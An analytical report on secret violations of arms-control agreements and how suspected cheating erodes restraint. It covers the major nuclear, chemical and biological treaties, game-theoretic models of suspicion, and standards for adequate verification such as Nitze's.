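# Secret violations of arms-control agreements, and how suspected cheating weakens restraint

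## What the agreements restrict and what counts as cheating

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion to hide it from seismic sensors. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear explosions, replied that its network had recorded nothing consistent with a test on that date. Both men could be right, because a test could have been too small for the network to detect. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, by the CNN journalists Hansler and Atwood, gives Floyd's figure for the detection threshold as about 500 tonnes of TNT, and DiNanno had spoken of Chinese preparations for tests "in the hundreds of tons". DiNanno gave no further details. A Chinese embassy spokesman said that China keeps to its moratorium on testing, while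 China's disarmament ambassador, according to Japan Today (2026), did not address the charge directly and complained of "false narratives". DiNanno also suggested that the alleged Chinese testing had prompted President Trump's call the year before to resume US nuclear tests.

Arms control, broadly defined, is any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Most of it takes the form of agreements that ban or cap weapons, materials, tests or activities, which this report calls restricted capabilities. A covert programme is work on a restricted capability that a state hides from the other parties. States have run such programmes, some of them large. Covert programmes matter because of what they produce, and because the mere possibility of one gives every other party a reason to hedge, even a party that would much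 prefer everyone to keep the agreement. The usual way to address that worry is verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement.

### The main agreements

The US Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) covers several decades of treaties and looser arrangements. Most of the disputed cases involve six treaties.

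| Agreement | What it restricts | How parties check, or checked, compliance | In force now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Bars all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check declared nuclear material and look for signs of undeclared material | Yes, with 191 parties; India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are outside it |
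| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), 1972 | Developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectorate; consultation between governments, and complaints to the UN Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), 1993 | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Declarations, and inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Yes |
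| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide sensor network, already running; on-site inspections only after entry into force | No; nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs are missing |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | US and Soviet, later Russian, land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001, then each side's own intelligence | No; the United States withdrew in August 2019 |
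| New START, 2010 | For the United States and Russia, 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side, exchanges of data, and each side's own intelligence | No; it lapsed in February 2026 |

Verification under New START broke down before the treaty ended. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the pandemic halted on-site inspections in 2020 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, leaving each government to rely largely on its own intelligence. Nothing has replaced the treaty. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release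 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Limits on artificial intelligence are so far only proposals. The closest measure in the Congressional Research Service's catalogue is a declaration of norms for military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

Much of the intelligence that a government falls back on comes from national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other remote systems it can use without entering the other side's territory. These work well for things that are big, hot or outdoors, such as missile silos, but can easily miss a laboratory inside an ordinary building. This is one reason it matters so much that only chemical plants get international inspectors, even though the biological and chemical conventions ban similar things. The United States rejected a proposed verification protocol for the biological convention under President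 George W. Bush.

The test ban treaty's sensor network has about 90% of its planned 337 stations and laboratories in operation, but the organisation that runs it has no legal authority to verify compliance and cannot send inspectors anywhere until the treaty enters into force. Member states get the data and draw their own conclusions. Entry into force is not close. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither, and Russia as having revoked its ratification in 2023. The "test ban commitments" that DiNanno said China had violated were therefore a signature and a voluntary moratorium, and the treaty's own procedure for settling such a dispute does not yet exist.

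### The forms a breach takes

The most familiar breach is diversion, in which a state puts something it has declared for peaceful use to a forbidden one. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines diversion for most NPT members as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". The last phrase matters because, as Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards*, inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, so a rule that required one as proof would be useless. A closely related breach is misuse, in which the state leaves the declared material alone and carries out undeclared production inside a plant that inspectors already visit.

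An undeclared site is a facility that a state should have reported to inspectors but did not. A government that expects inspectors at its declared plants has a reason to do prohibited work elsewhere, as Iraq did. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that annual visits to declared facilities had almost entirely missed. The IAEA's main response to the problem has been the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives its inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. By December 2024 the protocol was in force in 143 countries.

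Even so, the IAEA can vouch fully for only some states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61 states with the protocol and 31 without it, the agency could conclude this only about the material they had declared, so it had not ruled out undeclared work in those 92 states. Hardly anyone suspects most of them of cheating; the agency either has not finished evaluating them or lacks the access to do so.

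Some agreements define what they forbid so loosely that it can be hard to say whether a state has breached them. The test ban forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The United States reads the ban as zero yield, and on that reading it has accused Russia of "supercritical" tests, which produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Under the biological convention, whether work on a pathogen is allowed depends on its purpose. A state may grow a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and an inspector looking at the culture could not tell which was intended.

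In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA described "diversion" as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson objects that, if this were the whole definition, a state could escape the ban on nuclear weapons by never declaring its material. He seems clearly right, since the agency's model agreement with NPT members refers to material "required to be safeguarded", whether or not the state has declared it.

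A state can also shorten its path to a weapon without breaking any rule. Dual-use technology has both permitted civilian uses and restricted military ones, and the NPT encourages civilian nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, lists dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive, and its members control the sale of these items. But a state can lawfully own many of them. It can even take nuclear material out of normal safeguards for a permitted military use such as submarine propulsion, provided that it tells the IAEA and arranges for the material's return. A nervous neighbour may still treat these lawful activities as violations, because it cares about how long the remaining steps to a weapon would take.

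A state that wants to take those remaining steps can do so by breakout, a fast and open dash to the restricted capability from its declared facilities, or by sneak-out, slow progress at hidden ones. Inspectors will notice a breakout, since even expelling them would be a warning, so defending against it depends mainly on how long other governments then have to act. They can't respond to a sneak-out until somebody notices it, which may be years after it begins. A state can also combine the two, preparing in secret and finishing in public. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and has since declared six nuclear tests, all of which the test-ban network detected.

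### Proof and suspicion

Under the NPT, there is a formal procedure for deciding whether a state is in breach. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who passes the report to its Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board must refer any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council. Carlson counted six states that the Board had reported by June 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The usual standard of proof in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, and the model agreement allows the Board to act on less than a definitive finding. It may report a state when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A government that refuses access to inspectors can therefore be reported to the Security Council without proof that it diverted anything. Carlson argues that the agency must still seriously investigate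 any reasonable explanation the state offers before drawing a negative conclusion.

Outside such procedures, governments judge one another. The best-known example is the US State Department's annual compliance report. Intelligence agencies supply the evidence and the director of national intelligence concurs in the result, according to the U.S. Department of State (2024). The range of accusations can change quickly. Russia was the only country profiled in the biological weapons section of the 2018 edition, and profiles of other countries appeared in 2019, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An entry in the report may well be correct, but it is a charge by an interested party, based on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see.

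A violation counts as proven when inspectors, captured records or the state's own admission have convinced people other than the accuser. Anything less is a suspicion, and some suspicions are false alarms, in which a state appears to be cheating but is complying. The alleged Chinese explosion of June 2020 remains a suspicion. The sensor data do not support the charge, though they cannot rule out a test too small for the network to detect, and Washington has not published any other evidence it may have.

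Proving a violation does not by itself repair an agreement. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the US Senate that he would seek agreements that were "verifiable and enforceable", but an agreement can have one quality without the other.

### Why a state would sign and then cheat

A government may sign an agreement it plans to break because a secret weapon gives it a greater advantage when the agreement holds a rival back than it would in an open arms race. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states have long used arms control competitively as well as cooperatively, with examples ranging from ancient Sparta and Rome to the Cold War. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States imposed on Japan a naval ratio of ten to six in their own favour, and Germany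 and Japan sought an advantage by cheating on their commitments.

Governments may also cheat out of fear. The Congressional Research Service records a standing complaint among American critics that, without strict enforcement, the United States will keep to the terms while others do not. A government that believes this about its rival may keep a hidden programme as insurance. It would give the programme up if it could be sure the rival was complying, so better verification might solve the problem. Verification might only inconvenience a government that cheats for advantage, because that government would want the programme even if its rival complied. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, so a rival that discovers a programme kept as insurance will probably take it for a bid for superiority and respond in kind. This is a case of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state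 takes for its own safety make another less safe.

A weapons programme can also continue after a treaty is signed because nobody shuts it down. Weapons laboratories have budgets, staff and patrons in government before negotiations begin, and a leader who signs may lack the power, knowledge or will to close them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that some advocates of disarmament think dismantling such organisations is the most important thing an agreement can do, more important than reducing the number of weapons. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention in 1972 and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. This fits the explanation, but advantage or fear would explain it nearly as well. Motives are hard to establish when the cheater's archives are closed, and one government may contain people acting on all three.

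### Four views of the problem

People disagree about how serious secret cheating is. Some argue that suspicion alone can end restraint, because a government that cannot rule out a rival's covert programme will start its own, whether or not the rival has one. Others argue that imperfect verification is enough, because it only has to catch a militarily significant violation, one large enough to change what the cheater could do in a crisis or war. A third view is that inspection reveals too much, since a state that shows enough to prove its compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. This conflict is known as the transparency-security trade-off. Still others hold that accusations do more harm than most violations, because an accusation nobody can settle may wreck an agreement that would have survived a minor breach. The disagreement depends largely on three questions of fact: whether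 a serious programme can stay hidden, whether suspicion has made states abandon limits, and whether exposure brings a response that restores them.

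## The view that suspicion alone can end restraint

A government that keeps to an arms limit takes the risk that its rival is secretly breaking it. If the rival hides its programme well, the government will discover the violation only when the weapon already exists. People who think suspicion alone can end restraint argue that this risk can lead two governments to abandon an agreement they both want, because neither can be sure enough that the other is complying. Their argument does not assume that most states cheat or want to.

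Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains the reasoning with a story from Rousseau. If a group of hunters all stay at their posts, they can trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. Jervis compares the stag to disarmament, and the hungry hunter to a state that has disarmed while others have not.

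A hunter could have several reasons to fear that another will leave the hunt. The other man might not understand the plan, might be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or might have doubts about a third hunter. Voicing the fear makes matters worse, because a man who calls his companions unreliable sounds ready to leave. DiNanno's charge that China had secretly tested a weapon may have had this effect. Beijing now has more reason to expect American tests, whether or not China tested.

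States face difficulties that the hunters do not. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government may trust its rival today and still fear whoever comes next. States also face the security dilemma, in which the arms that protect one state can threaten others. The navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. Between the world wars Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure", and he may well have meant it, but Britain's ships were still dangerous to Japan.

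Governments often fail to see how threatening they look. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told a Senate committee that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. The rival then arms out of fear, which seems to confirm the original suspicion.

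Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 that ranks the outcomes of a rivalry in almost the same way as the hunters would. It concerned railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Its author never considered the possibility that neither side would build, which an agreement might have secured.

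### When restraint stops paying

How much doubt a state can tolerate depends on how much it values each outcome. Suppose a state values the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival secretly arms |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the limit | 3 | −4 |
| Government arms | 2 | 1 |

This government ranks the outcomes as in a stag hunt. Shared restraint is best. Arming against a restrained rival comes second, because the government mainly wants to be safe and the advantage is not worth what the weapons cost. An arms race comes third, and keeping the limit while the rival secretly arms is by far the worst.

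Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that the rival is secretly arming. On average, restraint is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 3 − 7*p*, and arming is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 6*p* is less than 1, which means *p* must be below 1 in 6, or about 17%.

A government that is 80% sure of its rival's honesty will therefore arm, even though it would rather have kept the agreement. If the rival makes the same estimate, both will arm because of mistaken suspicions, and each will get a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3.

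The threshold is so low because one mistake loses much more than the other. Arming against an honest rival loses 1 point (from 3 to 2), while trusting a dishonest one loses 5 (from 1 to −4). The threshold is the smaller loss divided by the sum of the two, or 1/(1 + 5), and it changes greatly if the values change.

| Change to the example | Suspected chance of cheating at which restraint stops paying |
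|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Surprise does more harm: −9 instead of −4 | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| Surprise does less harm: −1 instead of −4 | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| Arming costs half a point less | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| Arming costs one point more | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| The surprised state draws level halfway through the period | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| The surprised state draws level after a tenth of the period | 2 in 3 (67%) |

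Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent, because it would have time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would be in grave danger by the time it was sure of an aggressor's intentions. The American argument over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb was also about how much danger a country would face if its rival moved first. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the United States could survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates replied: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could have disagreed about what to do even if they had given the same odds of a Soviet bomb.

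Cheap weapons make restraint fragile. In the example, if arming cost one point less, arming against an honest rival would be worth exactly as much as shared restraint, and the threshold would fall to zero. Domestic politics also matters, because a government whose arms industry wants the contracts will be less deterred by the expense than one with urgent needs at home.

Catching up quickly matters because it shortens the time a surprise lasts. Jervis points out that a state which can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, instead of having to choose at the same time. Where attack is easy and wars are short, it can't wait, because the war may be over before its factories deliver anything.

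Jervis sorted military situations by whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Restraint is hardest when attack is easier and the two kinds of weapon look alike, roughly as in Europe before 1914. It is easiest when defence is stronger and the weapons differ, because an aggressor must build recognisably offensive weapons before it can attack. Jervis assumed that states could hardly ever disguise such preparations. If covert programmes are easier to hide than he assumed, states get less warning than he expected, even in the safest situation.

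He concludes that an agreement is in the best position when a state would lose little from a rival's cheating but a lot from the agreement's collapse. In the example, lowering the value of an arms race from 1 to −1 raises the threshold from 1 in 6 to 1 in 4, because a government that dreads an arms race will tolerate more doubt before it starts one.

### How a few hostile states can unsettle the rest

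The arithmetic so far assumes that the governments are suspicious. But if both want the agreement, and each knows that the other wants it, neither has an obvious reason for suspicion. Jervis answered partly that governments misunderstand their situation. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, offer an explanation that does not require misunderstanding. A small chance that the other side is truly hostile may be enough to create suspicion, because each government must also consider what that chance will lead its rival to do.

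This view builds on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a householder with a gun coming face to face with an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and either may fire first for that reason alone.

In the model of Baliga and Sjöström, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. This cost includes political and moral costs as well as money. A few governments would build whatever their rival did. A government that is almost indifferent will then build too, because even a slight chance of facing one of these hostile rivals is enough to decide the matter. Slightly more reluctant governments can foresee this before anyone has built anything, so they see a higher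 chance of facing an armed rival, and some of them decide to build as well.

Suppose that 10% of states arm regardless, and that each of the others, the conditional states, arms once its suspicion passes its own threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 50%. No state can tell which kind of rival it faces, so its suspicion equals the share of states it expects to arm. A suspicion of 10% exceeds the thresholds of one-fifth of the conditional states, or 18% of all states, so the expected share rises to 28%. That exceeds the thresholds of 56% of the conditional states, and the share rises to about 60%. No threshold is above 50%, so all the remaining states then arm.

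If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 150%, the share rises from 10% to 16%, then to just under 20%, and settles at 25%. A state with a threshold above 100% would never arm, even if it were certain that its rival had.

The difference lies in how many more states arm as suspicion rises. When thresholds stop at 50%, each extra percentage point of suspicion adds 1.8 points to the share arming, so each increase is larger than the last. When thresholds extend to 150%, an extra point adds only 0.6, so the increases shrink and the share levels off. The number of hostile states matters less than one might expect. If only 1% armed regardless of suspicion, the share would still reach 100% with thresholds of up to 50%, but in six steps instead of three. With thresholds of up to 150%, it would level off at about 3%.

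The milder result depends on some states never arming. If the thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 100%, so that every state would arm against a rival it knew to be arming, each increase would still be smaller than the last, but the total would gradually rise to 100%. Baliga and Sjöström assume that every government would arm against a rival it knew to be arming, which helps explain why their main result is so stark. Under a condition on how costs vary, their model has only one equilibrium (a set of choices that no government would want to change on its own), and in that equilibrium every government arms.

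To state their condition exactly, let *c* be a government's cost of arming, *d* the harm of being unarmed against an armed rival, and F(*c*) the share of governments whose cost is no higher than *c*. The spread reaches everyone if F(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* at every level of cost. This means that, for any government, enough others must be keener to arm that the expected harm from meeting one of them is at least as large as the cost of arming. If keen governments are rare, the condition fails, and restraint can survive as long as being ahead is worth little. In the percentage example, if all the conditional states had thresholds between 20% and 50%, a 10% chance of a hostile rival would not lead any of them to arm.

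For a similar reason, the spread does not occur in an earlier model that Andrew Kydd published in 1997. Its states are either greedy or security-seeking, and if greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. For instance, if every security-seeker had the threshold of 1 in 6, a 10% chance of meeting a greedy state would lead none of them to arm. The spread requires thresholds that vary gradually across states, so that some state is always close to arming. Baliga and Sjöström find that it also cannot happen if both governments know the true preferences of one of them.

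Talking can also stop an arms race. This matters for arms-control agreements because a treaty with no court to enforce it is, strictly speaking, only talk. Suppose each government can call itself a hawk or a dove before it decides whether to arm. The governments most reluctant to arm say dove, and they hold back if they hear dove in return. Moderately tough governments mainly want to match their rival, and they say hawk because doing so removes the uncertainty about what the rival will do. If both governments say hawk, both hold back, but if one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If hostile governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

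But the most hostile governments also send the "dove" message, because it is the most likely to keep the rival unarmed, and then they arm immediately. Baliga and Sjöström argue that no pattern of messages can prevent this deception, because a hostile government will never choose to reveal itself. Peaceful states can use talk to escape an otherwise certain arms race, but only if they accept that a rival will occasionally betray them.

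### Rivals that cheat by policy

Some critics of arms control think this view is too generous to the other side. David Trachtenberg, a former US deputy under secretary of defense, argues that the Soviet Union tried to exploit the American habit of compliance while cheating itself, and that Russia's record is hardly better. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he adds that neither Moscow nor Beijing shares the American aim of stability, since both want to replace the international order that stability would preserve. He quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other", and the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States, for example, could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but does not need one.

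In the numerical example, a rival of this kind would value arming against a restrained opponent at 4 instead of 2. It would then do better by arming whatever it expected the other side to do, so no reassurance would change its mind. When both players have such preferences, game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A government that suspects such a rival is right, and the agreement ends because of the rival's ambition. The two positions nonetheless support each other. Rivals that cheat by policy are the 10% who arm regardless, and each one discovered gives governments more reason to doubt states that have done nothing wrong.

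The evidence that Moscow has cheated repeatedly is strong. In *No Losers*, Perkovich, who favours arms control, lists a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a missile that violated the INF Treaty, incomplete compliance with the biological convention and assassinations with chemical weapons. He also suggests that closed states may find cheating less risky than democracies do because they have no opposition parties, independent organisations or free press to expose it.

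It is harder to say whether this amounts to a policy of cheating. Perkovich points out that the Soviet Union corrected the Krasnoyarsk violation, and that Russia completed the reductions New START required by 2018. He thinks a state may be tempted to cheat when the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Moscow may have seen the INF Treaty this way. Revising the terms might stop a government that cheats for that reason, but not one that cheats as a matter of policy. He adds that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, whereas the United States has tended to withdraw from them, and that the United States left both the missile-defence treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while the other side was complying.

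Trachtenberg also conflates the complaint that arms-control agreements are not worth having with the complaint that states break them. He cites the growth of Soviet missile forces after 1972 as proof that the missile-defence treaty failed, but the treaty limited defences, so this growth did not violate it. His argument about China rests on its ambitions and its nuclear build-up, and no agreement caps Chinese warheads. These are reasons to doubt that an agreement would be worth having, but they are not evidence that China would break one it had signed.

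Kydd's views are closer to the critics' than his work on reassurance might suggest. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2007), he concludes that Western governments were mostly right to see Moscow as untrustworthy during the Cold War. Yet he also thinks that trustworthy states can often prove themselves through costly signals, which *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) describes as gestures too risky for a state that plans to exploit its rival. Reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks to achieve cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his model with laboratory subjects and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, though the subjects did not face the risk of war.

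Costly signals are less helpful when other states fear a covert programme. A state can scrap missiles in front of cameras while running a hidden laboratory, so scrapping them is weak evidence that no such laboratory exists. To be convincing, the state would have to open up the places where it might be hiding something, and even an honest state may have reasons to refuse.

Mistaking an exploiter for a frightened state can be disastrous. Jervis argues that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a hostile government posing as a dove is the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. British leaders worried about how hard it was to judge Germany's real strength, but they thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk. The opposite mistake,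 treating a frightened state as an exploiter, produces an arms race that neither side wanted. A government that has suffered from one of these mistakes tends to make the other while trying to avoid a repeat.

### Where the argument overreaches

The government in the example chooses once, either to keep the limit or to arm. Real governments have more choices. Suppose this one keeps the limit but gives up half a point to stay ready, with plans prepared and staff who could start work quickly. If its readiness means that a surprise leaves it with 0 instead of −4, cautious restraint is worth 2.5 − 2.5*p*. That beats arming until the suspected chance of cheating reaches 1 in 3, twice the original threshold. Staying ready gives a doubtful government an alternative to breaking the agreement, though the rival may mistake the preparations for the start of a breakout.

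States do hedge in this way. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles studied how Europe's smallest states have dealt with their partners over several centuries. He found that most do not rely on trust and agree only to arrangements that protect them, for instance with opt-out clauses. Microstates are very different from nuclear rivals, but their record shows that governments can make agreements without much trust if the terms let them leave easily.

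The example also leaves out checking and responding, although Jervis thought both could help. Inspection eases immediate worries and gives warning of later ones. If a large bargain is divided into small steps, a state loses little if its rival cheats on any one of them. The view that imperfect verification is enough rests on repeated dealings and a fair chance of detection. Jervis added, however, that even perfect inspection can't guarantee what the rival will want in ten years.

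Suspicion doesn't always push a state towards arming, either. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) examined a different game, about bargaining and conflict, and found that aggression on one side encourages aggression on the other only if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a tougher rival makes a government more inclined to back down. Similarly, in the arms example, a government that values an arms race at −5 and being surprised at −4 will stay restrained however suspicious it becomes, because the race is the worse outcome. Such states have thresholds above 100%, and they probably include many that could not afford a race or that have a powerful ally to protect them.

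The limited spread of nuclear weapons suggests that such states are common. If the world resembled the example in which thresholds stop at 50%, a few determined proliferators should have led nearly all other states to build the weapons too. Yet only nine states have them, and the NPT has survived several cases of non-compliance. Of the six main agreements, only the INF Treaty ended in a dispute centred on an accusation of cheating.

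However, a count of surviving treaties overstates how well restraint withstands suspicion. It leaves out every agreement that mutual suspicion prevented governments from signing. It also counts a treaty as a success even if its members quietly prepared for its failure while remaining in it. Gray's remark points to another problem, which is that governments may mostly sign limits on things they did not much want, so doubts about compliance would matter little to them. The theory predicts more collapses than the count contains, but the count is not enough to determine how wrong the theory is.

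The collapse of an agreement also doesn't always show that suspicion was responsible. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats the fear of cheating as one of several drawbacks of an agreement, alongside the forces a state must give up and the political concessions a rival may demand in return. He thinks the great powers have shown little interest in arms control mainly because their leaders aren't frightened of going without it. During the Cold War, leaders became frightened enough only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and nothing comparable has happened since. If he is right, the great powers may have become less willing to tolerate doubt even though their suspicion of one another hasn't changed.

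## The view that imperfect verification is enough

A government can doubt that its rival is complying with an agreement and still decide that the agreement is worth keeping. The United States did so with New START after Russia stopped admitting inspectors and sending data. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department concluded that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024 and said it could not certify Russian compliance. But it was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, and it did not find that the violations threatened US national security. Two years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department had judged that any Russian excess during 2022 was not militarily significant.

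Washington responded by withholding its own data, but New START ran to its expiry date despite doubt about the warhead count. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that in September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year and the United States did not respond. The doubt may have made prolonging the limits less attractive.

People who think imperfect verification is enough would call the department's judgement sensible. They think an agreement is useful because it limits what a rival can do, and a handful of warheads on top of 1,550 would hardly add to that. They can accept verification that misses small breaches if it catches large ones in time.

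### Nitze's standard

For most of the first nuclear decade, the United States insisted that inspections be proven effective before it accepted any limits. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* traces a looser standard to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who made the case for modest arms control in 1961. They and their colleagues considered national technical means "adequate" for limited agreements if those means could deter militarily significant violations or detect them before they damaged national security.

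The best-known version of this view comes from Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms-control adviser, who had to defend the INF Treaty before the Senate. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes his definition of effective verification, which required that the United States be able to detect any militarily significant breach of the treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. This standard is nearly the same as Schelling and Halperin's, although Gallagher describes the Reagan administration's view of Moscow as much darker than theirs.

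In a December 1987 address, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze said that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of guaranteeing that every missile was found. The United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that kind of access to its own territory. But Nitze thought a few hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988), he told senators the following month that a hidden force would also become steadily less reliable, because commanders who could not flight-test their missiles would begin to doubt them. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, took a similar view, saying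 that Moscow could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective military force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, said the Pentagon's intelligence agency believed that Moscow might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 it had declared, whereas the State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet figure. Nitze replied that the Soviet data were broadly within the range of US estimates. Helms had found a real weakness, because a government that does not know how many missiles its rival started with cannot be sure that the rival has destroyed them all. The SS-20, the main missile in dispute, carried three warheads, so 300 of them would have carried 900 warheads.

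A discovery in 1990 cast doubt on Nitze's claim that training and basing would give a hidden force away. Early that year, East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, a shorter-range Soviet missile that the treaty covered, and the United States learned that three of Moscow's allies had them. The Soviet Union had not declared these 72 missiles, which were equal to only 4% of the 1,846 missiles it destroyed under the treaty, but 30% of the SS-23s. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, and the allies were not parties to it, so Washington called the episode a probable violation. The missiles never mattered, since the Soviet alliance was already falling apart, but three armies had possessed them without the United States noticing.

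### The timing test

Nitze's phrase "in time" implies that detecting a violation, deciding what to do and carrying out a response must together take less time than the violation needs to become militarily significant.

Suppose a hidden missile force would take 24 months to become useful. If monitoring takes 12 months to reveal it, the government argues over the evidence for five, and a counter-deployment takes six, the response is in place after 23 months, just in time. If allies demand more proof and the argument lasts eight months, the response takes 26 months and comes too late, even though the monitoring is just as good. A government with forces in reserve might need only one month to respond, so even with five months of argument, detection could take almost 18 months.

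When a violation brings an immediate advantage, other parties have no time to detect it and respond before the violator benefits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Daley writes that a system that detects a secret run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore argues for monitoring while the run is under way and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

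The IAEA has turned the standard's two parts, size and time, into inspection goals for declared nuclear material. The quantity goal is based on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that the agency cannot rule out being enough for a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. Inspectors must do enough at each plant for the agency to conclude that nobody diverted this much during an accounting period, whether all at once or a little at a time.

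The timeliness goal concerns a state that takes a significant quantity all at once. How soon inspectors must notice depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 months for either in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates are cautious because they assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

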